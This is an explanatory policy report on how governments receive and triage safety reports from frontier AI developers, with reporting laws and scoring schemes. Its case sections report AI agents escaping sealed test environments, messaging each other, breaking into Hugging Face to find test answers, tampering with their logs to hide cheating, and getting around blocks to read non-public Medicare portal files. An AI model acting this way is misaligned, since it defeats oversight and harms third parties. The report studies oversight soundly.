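# How governments respond when a frontier AI developer reports a safety concern

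## What a safety report is and what a government must decide about it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer is usually the first to know when one of its models can do something dangerous, has caused or nearly caused an incident, or has got past a safeguard. A safety report is the developer's notice to a government about such a problem. The government then has to judge how serious the problem is, consult experts in the threatened field, get more information or tests, and choose a response. In 2026, governments in the United States and Europe were still working out how to do this.

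Anthropic made one such report to the US State Department in 2026. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays Anadolu Agency and Axios, gives a department official's account. One of Anthropic's test models had submitted 19 nonimmigrant visa applications through a public form on the department's website in August, and one more in May. The department processed none of them, and the model did not compromise the department's systems.

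An official who receives this still has to find out how Anthropic arrived at a count of 20, whether there could be more, and whether a tester set a task that led to the form or the model got there without one. The application in May means that either the company knew about it at the time and the behaviour came back in August on a larger scale, or nobody noticed it for a while. Someone also has to decide whether to warn the many other agencies that take applications through public web forms. Anthropic published a report confirming several incidents, but it left out the names of the systems involved, so an official elsewhere could not have learned from it whether to check. The company also told a White House working group that the activity had stopped. That may well be true, but the government has only the company's word for it and must decide what further evidence it wants and whether getting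 it is worth the trouble.

### Three kinds of report

Suppose a developer's testers find that a new model can discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. No harm has happened, and perhaps nobody outside the company has used the model. The government has received a finding about a dual-use capability, one that helps defenders and researchers as well as attackers. The finding rests on a measurement, so the first step is to check what the testers asked the model to do, how much help they gave it, and whether someone else gets the same result.

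The official also needs to know who can already use the model. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers run new models internally for weeks or months before release. Their example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced capabilities relevant to cyberattack, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Those weeks give a government time to check the claim and prepare defenders, but the model is already in use during that time.

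An incident has already happened and may still be going on, so the official's first step is containment. The official needs to know whether it has stopped, who was affected and whether the company is preserving its logs. Finding out whether a laboratory can reproduce the behaviour can wait a day. A near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) leaves little to contain, so the useful first question is what prevented the harm. The answer is reassuring if a check at the State Department caught the visa applications, but not if they merely sat in a queue and harm was avoided by luck.

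A developer may also report that a safeguard has failed. A safeguard is anything meant to prevent harmful use of a model's abilities, such as its training to refuse certain requests, a filter on its answers, or the sealed environment in which testers run it. Officials may already know about the capability but not that the safeguard no longer contains it. They need to find out quickly who else knows the method and whether it works on other companies' models. Until a fix exists, each additional person who learns the details adds to the risk, whereas after an incident the people affected should be told as soon as possible.

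A single report can fit more than one category. The visa applications were an event, but a test model submitting forms to a live government website may also mean that a control on the test environment failed. If nobody had asked for the applications, the report also contains a finding about the model's tendencies. An official who filed the whole report as a near miss would follow up on the 20 applications but might never look at the test environment.

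There is disagreement over how far formal reporting should cover near misses. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better, because a broad duty would bury serious reports under trivial ones and companies would share less with each other if sharing could trigger a legal obligation. Both effects are plausible. But the paper comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. These firms would be subject to the duty, and voluntary reporting would let them choose what to pass on. A government that received reports only of completed harms would not have learned about the visa applications. The Forum also warns, more convincingly, that a mechanism for receiving reports does not by itself give anyone the capacity to act on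 them.

### The framework of Kolt and colleagues

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes who should report what to whom, and how the government should respond. Its ten authors came from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind. They draw on reporting in aviation, finance and healthcare, but they do not test their proposal.

They sort the information into three groups. Details of development and deployment (training methods, computing power, data, upcoming training runs, current uses) go only to government because they are commercially sensitive. Information on risks and harms, including test results, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities, goes to government, other participating developers and independent experts in universities and civil society. Information on mitigations goes to the same recipients,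 including cases where a developer's procedures did not work. An incident report would therefore describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture and training data. They decline to draw a precise boundary between the groups, which can overlap. A technique for controlling a model's behavior, for example, is both a safeguard and part of how the company builds its product.

Other developers receive information only if they contribute their own, a rule meant to stop companies from reading others' reports without filing any.

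Kolt and colleagues describe what a report could contain in two fields. In cybersecurity, a developer might describe an incident in which its model discovered new software vulnerabilities, wrote malware that criminals used, or got into a network without authorization. In biology, the results should include the model's marginal improvement over existing methods that use no AI. This is probably the most useful item in either field for an official, because a model that explains how to obtain a dangerous pathogen raises a different concern if the same explanation is already in a textbook.

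Once the report is in, the government evaluates it and decides on a response plan, and for this the framework gives it four things to do:

- consult experts inside government, for instance in national security or public health;
- ask the developer for more, such as its design decisions or organizational processes;
- request or run further safety evaluations, possibly with independent auditors;
- recommend changes to regulatory standards, such as the amount of computing power above which rules apply.

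One of these actions can lead to another. A public health expert may see that a biological test left out a critical step, which leads to a question for the developer and then to another test. The framework has no rule for when to stop. It also leaves open whether a report should be due a set number of days before or after deployment, or when a model crosses a capability threshold. The last item on the list is slow. Changing a compute threshold is a sensible response to a trend, but it does nothing about a model that is misbehaving now.

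Kolt and colleagues expect developers to hesitate to report because reports can leak trade secrets, damage a company's reputation, create legal liability, and put companies that report at a disadvantage to those that stay silent. A duty to disclose test results may also lead some companies to test less rigorously. They suggest "safe harbours", rules that shield a company from liability arising from its participation, together with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. If a safe harbour covers the incident as well as the act of reporting it, the people harmed may lose their claim, but if it covers too little, the company's lawyers will advise it to disclose only what the law requires.

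### Who should receive the report

Kolt and colleagues say a government body that receives safety reports needs four qualities. It needs information security, because a description of a dangerous capability is useful to anyone who wants to misuse it. It also needs the technical competence to draw its own conclusions from the reports, and governance capacity, meaning the staff, money and legal authority to carry out a response. Finally, it needs independence, which they define as the incentives and motivation to act systematically and impartially.

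No existing body is an obvious match for all four. In the United States, frontier models are tested by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, which Kolt and colleagues had named as a key recipient. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar testing for the British government. Both are strong on competence. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has a regulator's authority, since it supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act and has legal powers over their developers. Kolt and colleagues allow that different bodies might receive different kinds of information, with cyber findings going to a cybersecurity agency and biological findings to a biosecurity agency.

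In October 2026, the White House added another recipient, an interagency group called the Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" has been the administration's official term for AI since September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the group coordinates the federal effort to keep America in the lead. That goal is in tension with the group's duty to judge a leading American company's failures impartially.

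### Reporting duties by December 2026

California has a reporting duty in force under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies and members of the public can file reports confidentially through the portal of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which is linked from its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

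New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). The table gives the Act's terms as Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced them when she signed it in December 2025.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the most capable class, to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice sets the deadlines in days. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that surveys AI companies' safety practices, summarizes these deadlines and lists the promises companies had made voluntarily by late 2025.

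| Source of the duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the recipient may do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Access to, change to or theft of model weights, with death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control, with death or injury; a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed for this, and so materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | Review the report; send it to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies; publish anonymized yearly summaries from 2027 |
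| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | A safety incident at a large developer | 72 hours after the developer determines that it occurred | New York State, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | Assess large developers; issue annual reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | An incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days by severity; updates every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Request information, evaluate the model, require measures |
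| Anthropic's pledge (as of late 2025) | A model needs stronger protection than ASL-2, a lower tier of the company's safeguards | None given | A "relevant" US government entity | Only what other law allows |
| Google DeepMind's stated aim (as of late 2025) | A model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | None given | "Appropriate" government authorities | Only what other law allows |

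The Future of Life Institute found no comparable promise to notify governments from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

Whether an incident triggers a reporting duty matters more than the deadline for reporting it. On the known facts, the visa application case met none of the triggers in California's SB 53, so Anthropic had no deadline under that law. No one stole the model's weights, and no one died or was hurt. The California Legislature defined a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, and twenty unprocessed forms fall far short of that. The only trigger that requires no completed harm is deception of the developer, and the public account of the case mentions none. The EU definition also depends on what an incident leads to, so it looks no more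 likely to cover the case.

In a second case, one of Anthropic's models reported an invented murder to the Philadelphia police, and the company took more than two months to tell the police that the murder was invented, according to *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, from TRT Haber, the news site of Turkey's public broadcaster. If the event had met every definition in the table and Anthropic had discovered it on August 1, the reporting deadline would have been August 4 in New York, August 16 in California, and between August 3 and August 16 in the EU. But a false call that injures nobody is hard to fit under California's triggers, and the delay may not have broken any reporting deadline.

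Reporting rules cover dangerous capabilities found in testing even less well. In California, a test result is not a "critical safety incident", however alarming it is, and the state hears about it more slowly. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. A government that wants to hear about a capability before release therefore depends mostly on developers to disclose it voluntarily. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the federal government up to 30 days to assess frontier models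 before release.

SB 53's 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority suits the incident, so the most urgent reports may reach a police force that has never handled an AI model. The standard report must contain only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. SB 53 requires no analysis within its 15-day deadline and lets the company amend the report later, which weakens the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that tight deadlines produce premature analysis. The EU Code requires much more in the report, including the chain of events and the root cause. California officials will almost always need to ask the company for more information, and SB 53 does not expressly empower them to compel an answer.

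A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company in that class. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

### Whether federal action has changed the state laws

Congress could end the California duty with a single act, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no such act. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states on December 2 as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

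The administration had tried other means, none of them a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists them: an executive order of December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, a White House legislative framework in March, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July, under which a federal scheme would override some state AI laws where they conflict with it.

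The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, would originally have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas, including incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that reverses much of this by letting state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text was not yet public. The new version would also expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which improves the newer version's chances but does not guarantee that it will pass.

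SB 53 also allows developers to follow a federal reporting standard in place of California's. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will comply by following the federal standard, and if it fails to meet that standard, it violates the California act.

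According to TRT Haber, the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies on October 10 that they must notify federal authorities at once of agents that get out of control, or face the consequences. It called such reporting a national security duty, but according to UA.News it did not specify how it would monitor compliance or what would happen to a company that failed to report. Companies have good reasons to comply with the White House anyway, but without a statute behind it, the instruction looks closer to the voluntary pledges in the table than to the duties in California or the EU.

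## Two cases from 2026: the Hugging Face break-in and the Medicare portal

OpenAI had already had two serious incidents with runaway agents in 2026 when the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies in October to report such incidents at once. An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks on its own by running software and browsing the web. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website. In July, a group of OpenAI agents broke into the American company Hugging Face. The dates in both cases are known in unusual detail, so we can see how long each step took and who was responsible for the wait.

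### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which it describes as comparable in scale, could find and exploit software flaws. The company switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the tests in a sealed environment that was supposed to keep the models off the internet.

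Signs of trouble had been appearing for two months. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, in May agents in training runs began leaving each other messages on an internal service that supplied them with software packages. By May 26 some agents had used a flaw in that service to reach the internet, and around the same time an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. On-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the run could continue.

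On July 5, after the service had crashed, OpenAI's responders found that someone or something had administrator control of it. They took it offline that day. On July 6, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. On July 8, agents reached the internet through a different flaw. They were looking for the answers to their test problems, inferred that Hugging Face might host them, and broke into its production systems between July 11 and July 13. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data.

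Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an attack that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. By then the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

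OpenAI did not know either. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had touched its data. On July 19 another alert led OpenAI's responders to the agents' activity, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21.

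OpenAI does not appear to have told any government about the incident before the public learned of it. The only known report to an authority came from Hugging Face, which had notified law enforcement of the intrusion by July 16, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In describing its initial response, OpenAI mentions no government body. It names Hugging Face, JFrog, outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, and two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, which later reviewed the agents' behaviour.

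OpenAI may have filed a confidential report in California, and state law might have required it to. SB 53 requires developers to report when a model deceives them in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI says its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their logs to hide that they had cheated, but whether this materially raised that risk is debatable. If it did, and OpenAI discovered the event on July 20, the company had until August 4 to report it.

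Law enforcement therefore began with a complaint about an unknown attacker, and five days later a well-known company said its own test was to blame. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent. The Record could not determine whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint.

The companies handled the containment themselves. OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family by July 23, but on July 29 they found and shut down one more version. If an official had asked on July 24 whether the models were off, staff would probably have said yes, mistakenly but in good faith.

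Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The July 5 discovery is the most striking because it came six days before the break-in began and already showed that a safeguard had failed. A government that heard of it on July 6 could have asked OpenAI why it was safe to restart the evaluations the next day. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant, so even a prompt report might have described little more than a flaw in a supplier's software.

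### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. The agency Services Australia runs Medicare's statistics portal, which gives researchers totals for health spending and drug subsidies and holds no patient records. An OpenAI agent reached the portal during an internal test in which the company asked it to research public spending on medicine.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian eastern time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, where it got around blocks on some of its requests and retrieved both public and non-public files. Most accounts date this to June 18, because it was still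 that day in the United States. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives July 18, which is evidently a mistake.

OpenAI found the Medicare activity only because the Hugging Face break-in in July prompted it to search billions of past training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. Its security team had written up the case internally by August 12, but the company did not tell the Australian government for another four weeks. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It had planned to give agencies a detailed account at the end of its investigation, but later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

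OpenAI had at least one chance to raise the matter in person. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman did not mention it. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) cites the Guardian for this.

At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, OpenAI's security team finally sent a five-paragraph email to an address where Services Australia collects cybersecurity tips from the public. Under the heading of a security vulnerability, the team reported that an OpenAI model had got past the public interface without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, took credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. The company offered a briefing and supporting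 evidence.

### What the Australian government did first

Nobody at Services Australia saw the email that day. The agency checked the inbox once a day, and its cybersecurity team saw the message at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, September 11. On Monday the team began checking whether the flaw was real, warned other technology executives in the agency and started to secure the system. Analysts continued overnight, and on September 15 the team confirmed the flaw and the agency notified the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that also handles national cyber defence.

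On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing cases in which its models misbehave, with six reports as its first examples. The Medicare case did not appear to be among them. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* points to a likely reason. The framework puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, and the six published reports came from faster tracks. It makes sense to delay telling the public about a flaw until the owner has fixed it, but that does not justify a delay in telling the owner.

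The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22, 12 days after the company had offered a technical briefing. Officials held the briefing with the company that day. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said the government had not been confident until then that it knew what the agent had been doing.

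By then government staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public from New York on September 23, already September 24 in Australia, after telephoning Altman. He said the company had taken "way too long" and called the way it had notified the government unacceptable. The government announced several steps at once:

- It closed the portal and arranged to move the data to better protected systems.
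- It opened a forensic investigation, with ASD's help, into what the agent had done and which other systems it had touched.
- It set up a taskforce, led by the prime minister's department, to review how agencies handle cyber incidents that involve AI.
- It sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the case to the police.

The inquiry also had to explain why the government's own systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, but a prosecution looks difficult because such offences usually depend on what a person intended, and Marles stressed that nobody had asked the agent to break in.

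Ministers were careful to describe the harm as minor. OpenAI's models had visited three other websites: those of the Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. Marles said these visits appeared to be "entirely normal" and had reached only public information, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. He may have been right about what the agents obtained, but according to the later timeline, one tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before moving on to Medicare. Investigators need to know about failed attempts too. By October 10 OpenAI had notified Australia of a sixth affected government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

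### The hearing of October 6 and its aftermath

OpenAI and Anthropic stayed away from an Australian Senate committee's hearing on AI on October 1, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026) had reported they would. Five days later, both companies gave evidence to a joint parliamentary committee in Sydney. Altman declined to appear, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

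Kwon began by apologising for the access and for the company's response. He told the committee that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that it would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* adds that the company was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, would monitor new models more closely during training, and would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Kwon also described the breach as "not super sophisticated", probably to reassure, but this is less reassuring to a government whose defences did not detect it.

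The case gave the government another argument for the dedicated AI safety legislation it wants to introduce in 2027. On November 23, Gallagher tabled almost 100 pages of correspondence at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Without them, the public would know how long OpenAI took to report but much less about how long the report took to move through the government.

Anthropic's witnesses told the October hearing that a review of the company's transcripts had found no unauthorized interactions with Australian government systems. But the company had disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic made these breaches public itself, in a single disclosure, whereas Hugging Face announced the attack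 on its systems before the developer responsible knew of its role. Anthropic's disclosure gave other governments a reason to ask whether their own systems were affected, but it came more than three months after the earliest tests began.

### Delay, first contact and detection

The table compares the two OpenAI cases. For the Medicare case, it follows common usage in giving the American date for the access and Australian dates for later events.

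| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access began | July 11 | June 18 |
| OpenAI knew of its role | July 20 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI told the affected organization | July 20 | September 10 |
| First known notice to an authority | By July 16, from Hugging Face | September 10, from OpenAI |
| Public learned of the breach | July 16; of OpenAI's role, July 21 | September 24 |

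Australian ministers repeatedly cited a figure of 84 days, which is the time from the access to the email. That count starts on an American date and ends on an Australian one, and in a single time zone it is 83 days. OpenAI did not know about the breach for most of that time. It took up to 55 days to find the activity and then at least 29 more to report it.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the 29 days between discovery and the email. If the duties in force or planned elsewhere had covered the Medicare case, and OpenAI had discovered it on August 12, the report would have been due by August 15 under New York's 72-hour rule and by August 27 under California's 15-day rule. The email would have been two weeks late even under California's rule. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 55 days before discovery. A developer that seldom reviews its logs would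 not breach these deadlines by failing to report events it never noticed.

The table fits the idea that OpenAI reports faster when an incident is already public, but two cases are too few to show it, and the cases differ in other ways. In July, OpenAI had compromised systems to contain and credentials to cancel, while in August it was sorting through an enormous archive of old runs. Still, the delay in the second case left the flaw in the portal open. Services Australia could have begun to close it before OpenAI finished investigating if it had received one sentence about where the problem was.

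After the email arrived, the government took another two weeks to tell the public. This delay is easier to excuse, since the government was checking a claim from outside and the data were not sensitive, but it was also easier to avoid. The email sat unread for about a day and a half. After the team read it, another 11 days passed before anyone at the agency contacted the company, which had offered to explain. Gallagher accepted that the agency could handle the inbox better, and noted that the inbox attracts hoaxes.

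OpenAI's security team had a reason to choose this address, because security researchers normally report flaws to an inbox of this kind. But OpenAI was reporting more than a flaw, since its own system had used the flaw to enter a government server. Although the email disclosed this, its heading and address marked it as a vulnerability report, and Services Australia treated it as one. Its team spent the first working days confirming that the flaw existed. That was useful, but it did not establish what the agent had done, which is the first thing to find out in an incident. A telephone call to ASD or the cyber security coordinator would probably have brought in the right people much sooner. That would have required OpenAI to know whom to call and Australia to have someone ready to answer.

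No government found the problem in either case. Hugging Face detected the July attack with its own monitoring, and OpenAI then needed both a new alert and a conversation with Hugging Face to work out that the attack came from its own test. Australia's agencies had no indication of the June breach until they read the email. If Hugging Face had missed the July intrusion, OpenAI would not have started the review that uncovered the June breach, or not when it did, so Australia learned of the breach largely because a private company in the United States had good security monitoring.

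## Triage: checking, classifying and ranking a report

After reading OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal, Services Australia took 11 days to ask the company what its agent had done. An office that receives safety reports is less likely to have such a delay if it follows the same steps for every report. Triage consists of checking a report, classifying it by field, and ranking it by severity and urgency.

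### The steps in order

The office first confirms the sender's identity. It can do this in minutes by calling the developer on a number it already holds, not one given in the message. The inbox that OpenAI wrote to attracts hoaxes, and a convincing fake could persuade an agency to shut down a working system or describe its defences to a stranger. Some reports include details that help verify them. OpenAI's email mentioned a small test file the agent had created on the server, and finding that file, if it was still there, would have supported both the sender's identity and the claim. An office should still read a report it cannot authenticate, since an employee who reports against the company's wishes may have good reason to stay anonymous.

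The office should preserve the evidence next, because it cannot do so later. The developer should keep its logs, the instructions it gave the model, and a copy of the exact version involved. Companies replace models often, and nobody can reproduce a version's behaviour once it is gone. Similarly, the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP) includes controlling the scene to prevent loss of information in the initial response to a radiation incident. The affected agency also holds evidence, and may destroy it by fixing the system before copying the server logs. A model may also tamper with its own logs, as OpenAI's model tried to do, so the office should ask for records that the model could not reach.

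The office then checks whether harm is continuing. If it is, containment starts at once, alongside the remaining steps. If the developer says the activity has stopped, the office should ask how the developer knows. In July, OpenAI's staff thought it had stopped, but another version of the research model was still running.

The field assigned to a report (cybersecurity, biology, loss of control and so on) determines which experts see it. The office should choose the field from the report's content, not from a heading like the one that misled Services Australia, and should allow more than one. Checking for related reports at this point also helps, since several minor events may have the same cause.

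The office then rates the report's severity and, separately, its confidence that the report is right. Finally, it sets a deadline for the next decision. This should be something that someone can decide with incomplete information, such as whether to warn other agencies by noon tomorrow, rather than an open-ended instruction to "investigate further."

### Severity and confidence

Suppose one report describes a danger that would kill 100 people, and the evidence is conclusive. Another describes a danger that would kill 1,000 but has only a one-in-ten chance of being real. Both work out to 100 expected deaths, but they call for different responses, so an office should not record only that figure. The first report needs no more checking, and the office should go straight to a response. For the second, a week of testing might show that the danger does not exist or that it would kill 1,000 people,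 ten times the expected figure. The office may still need some precautions during that week, especially if the harm would be irreversible.

Existing systems often blend severity and confidence into one rating. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. It has an optional factor called Report Confidence, which *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) lists among the factors that update the base score. Someone who sees only the final number cannot tell how much of it reflects doubt. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorts incidents into numbered categories. Category 5, a "moderate incident", covers both an attack on a small organization and preliminary indications of activity against a large organization or the government. Law enforcement leads the response to both.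 This is a reasonable shortcut for an agency that sees weak signals all the time, but a local police force should probably not be the first to handle an early sign that an AI agent has entered a government network.

The office could rate its confidence in a report by the source of the evidence. Confidence is low when the office has only the developer's summary, higher when it has seen the logs, and higher still when someone outside the company has reproduced the result or found traces of the incident. The same scale applies to reassuring reports, because a developer that calls an event minor may not have looked very hard. The office should therefore record both the most likely outcome and the worst one the evidence still allows.

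### CISA's decision tree for software flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ranks software flaws with a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). CVSS produces a number, in steps of 0.1 according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), and leaves the reader to decide what to do about it. SSVC ends in one of four instructions. CISA (2022) defines five inputs for it:

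| Input | Possible values | What the analyst considers |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | None, public proof of concept, active | Whether attackers already use the flaw, or a method for using it is public |
| Automatable | No, yes | Whether an attacker can reliably automate every stage from finding targets to exploiting them |
| Technical impact | Partial, total | How much control over the software, or information from it, an attacker gains |
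| Mission prevalence | Minimal, support, essential | Whether government bodies or critical infrastructure depend on the software for essential functions |
| Public well-being | Minimal, material, irreversible | Physical, environmental, financial and psychological harm to people |

The analyst merges the last two into one rating, which is high if the software is essential or the harm irreversible, low if both values are minimal, and medium otherwise. The tree has 36 branches because exploitation has three possible values, automation two, technical impact two and the merged rating three.

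Of the 36 branches, 18 end in Track, which means that the flaw needs no action now and its owner can patch it on the normal schedule. Four end in Track*, which has the same schedule but closer monitoring. Ten end in Attend, which means that supervisors get involved, the organization may publish a notice, and the patch should come sooner than usual. The last four end in Act, which means that leaders usually meet to agree on a response and the patch should come as soon as possible. All four Act branches require active exploitation.

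OpenAI's Medicare email shows how a triage decision can depend on one input, in this case whether the flaw counts as actively exploited. The flaw was automatable, because the agent needed no account or password and worked by itself. By OpenAI's account the technical impact was partial, and a portal that publishes statistics and holds no patient records probably rates low for mission and well-being. CISA's definition of active exploitation requires reliable evidence that "cyber threat actors" have used the flaw, with public reporting from a credible source. An AI company's test agent is not obviously a threat actor, and nothing was public yet. Read literally, the definition puts exploitation at "none", and the tree gives Track. If the analyst counts the agent's own intrusion as exploitation, the tree gives Attend.

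The guide has no value for "unknown", so when analysts lack an answer, they choose the most reasonable assumption from prior events, which CISA says "requires reliable historical evidence". A lot of this evidence exists for software flaws, and *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) fills in the tree largely from existing data. It marks exploitation as active if a flaw appears in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, if attackers have used it in a ransomware campaign, or if VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, has recorded attacks using it, including attacks on decoy computers. It marks a proof of concept if VulnCheck's database contains working attack code or the flaw's description includes certain keywords. It marks everything else as "none". That default is tolerable where many organizations are looking for attacks, but in the Medicare case it would have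 been wrong for nearly three months.

### CISA's score for incidents

CISA has a separate method for incidents, the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS). Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, in effect since 2017, civilian federal agencies report an incident within an hour of their security team identifying it. CISA replies within another hour with a tracking number and a risk rating. An agency may send its best estimate and correct it later, and the analysis of causes waits until the end. The rating has eight inputs:

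| Input | What it measures | Who normally supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | Effect on services, from none to the loss of a critical service | Reporting agency |
| Information impact | Type of data lost or damaged | Reporting agency |
| Recoverability | Time and outside help needed to recover | Reporting agency |
| Location of observed activity | How deep in the network it occurred, up to safety systems | Reporting agency |
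| Observed activity | What the attacker did | Based on the attack method, if known |
| Actor characterization | Type of attacker | CISA |
| Cross-sector dependency | How far other sectors rely on the affected one | CISA |
| Potential impact | National effect if the affected organization lost all service | CISA |

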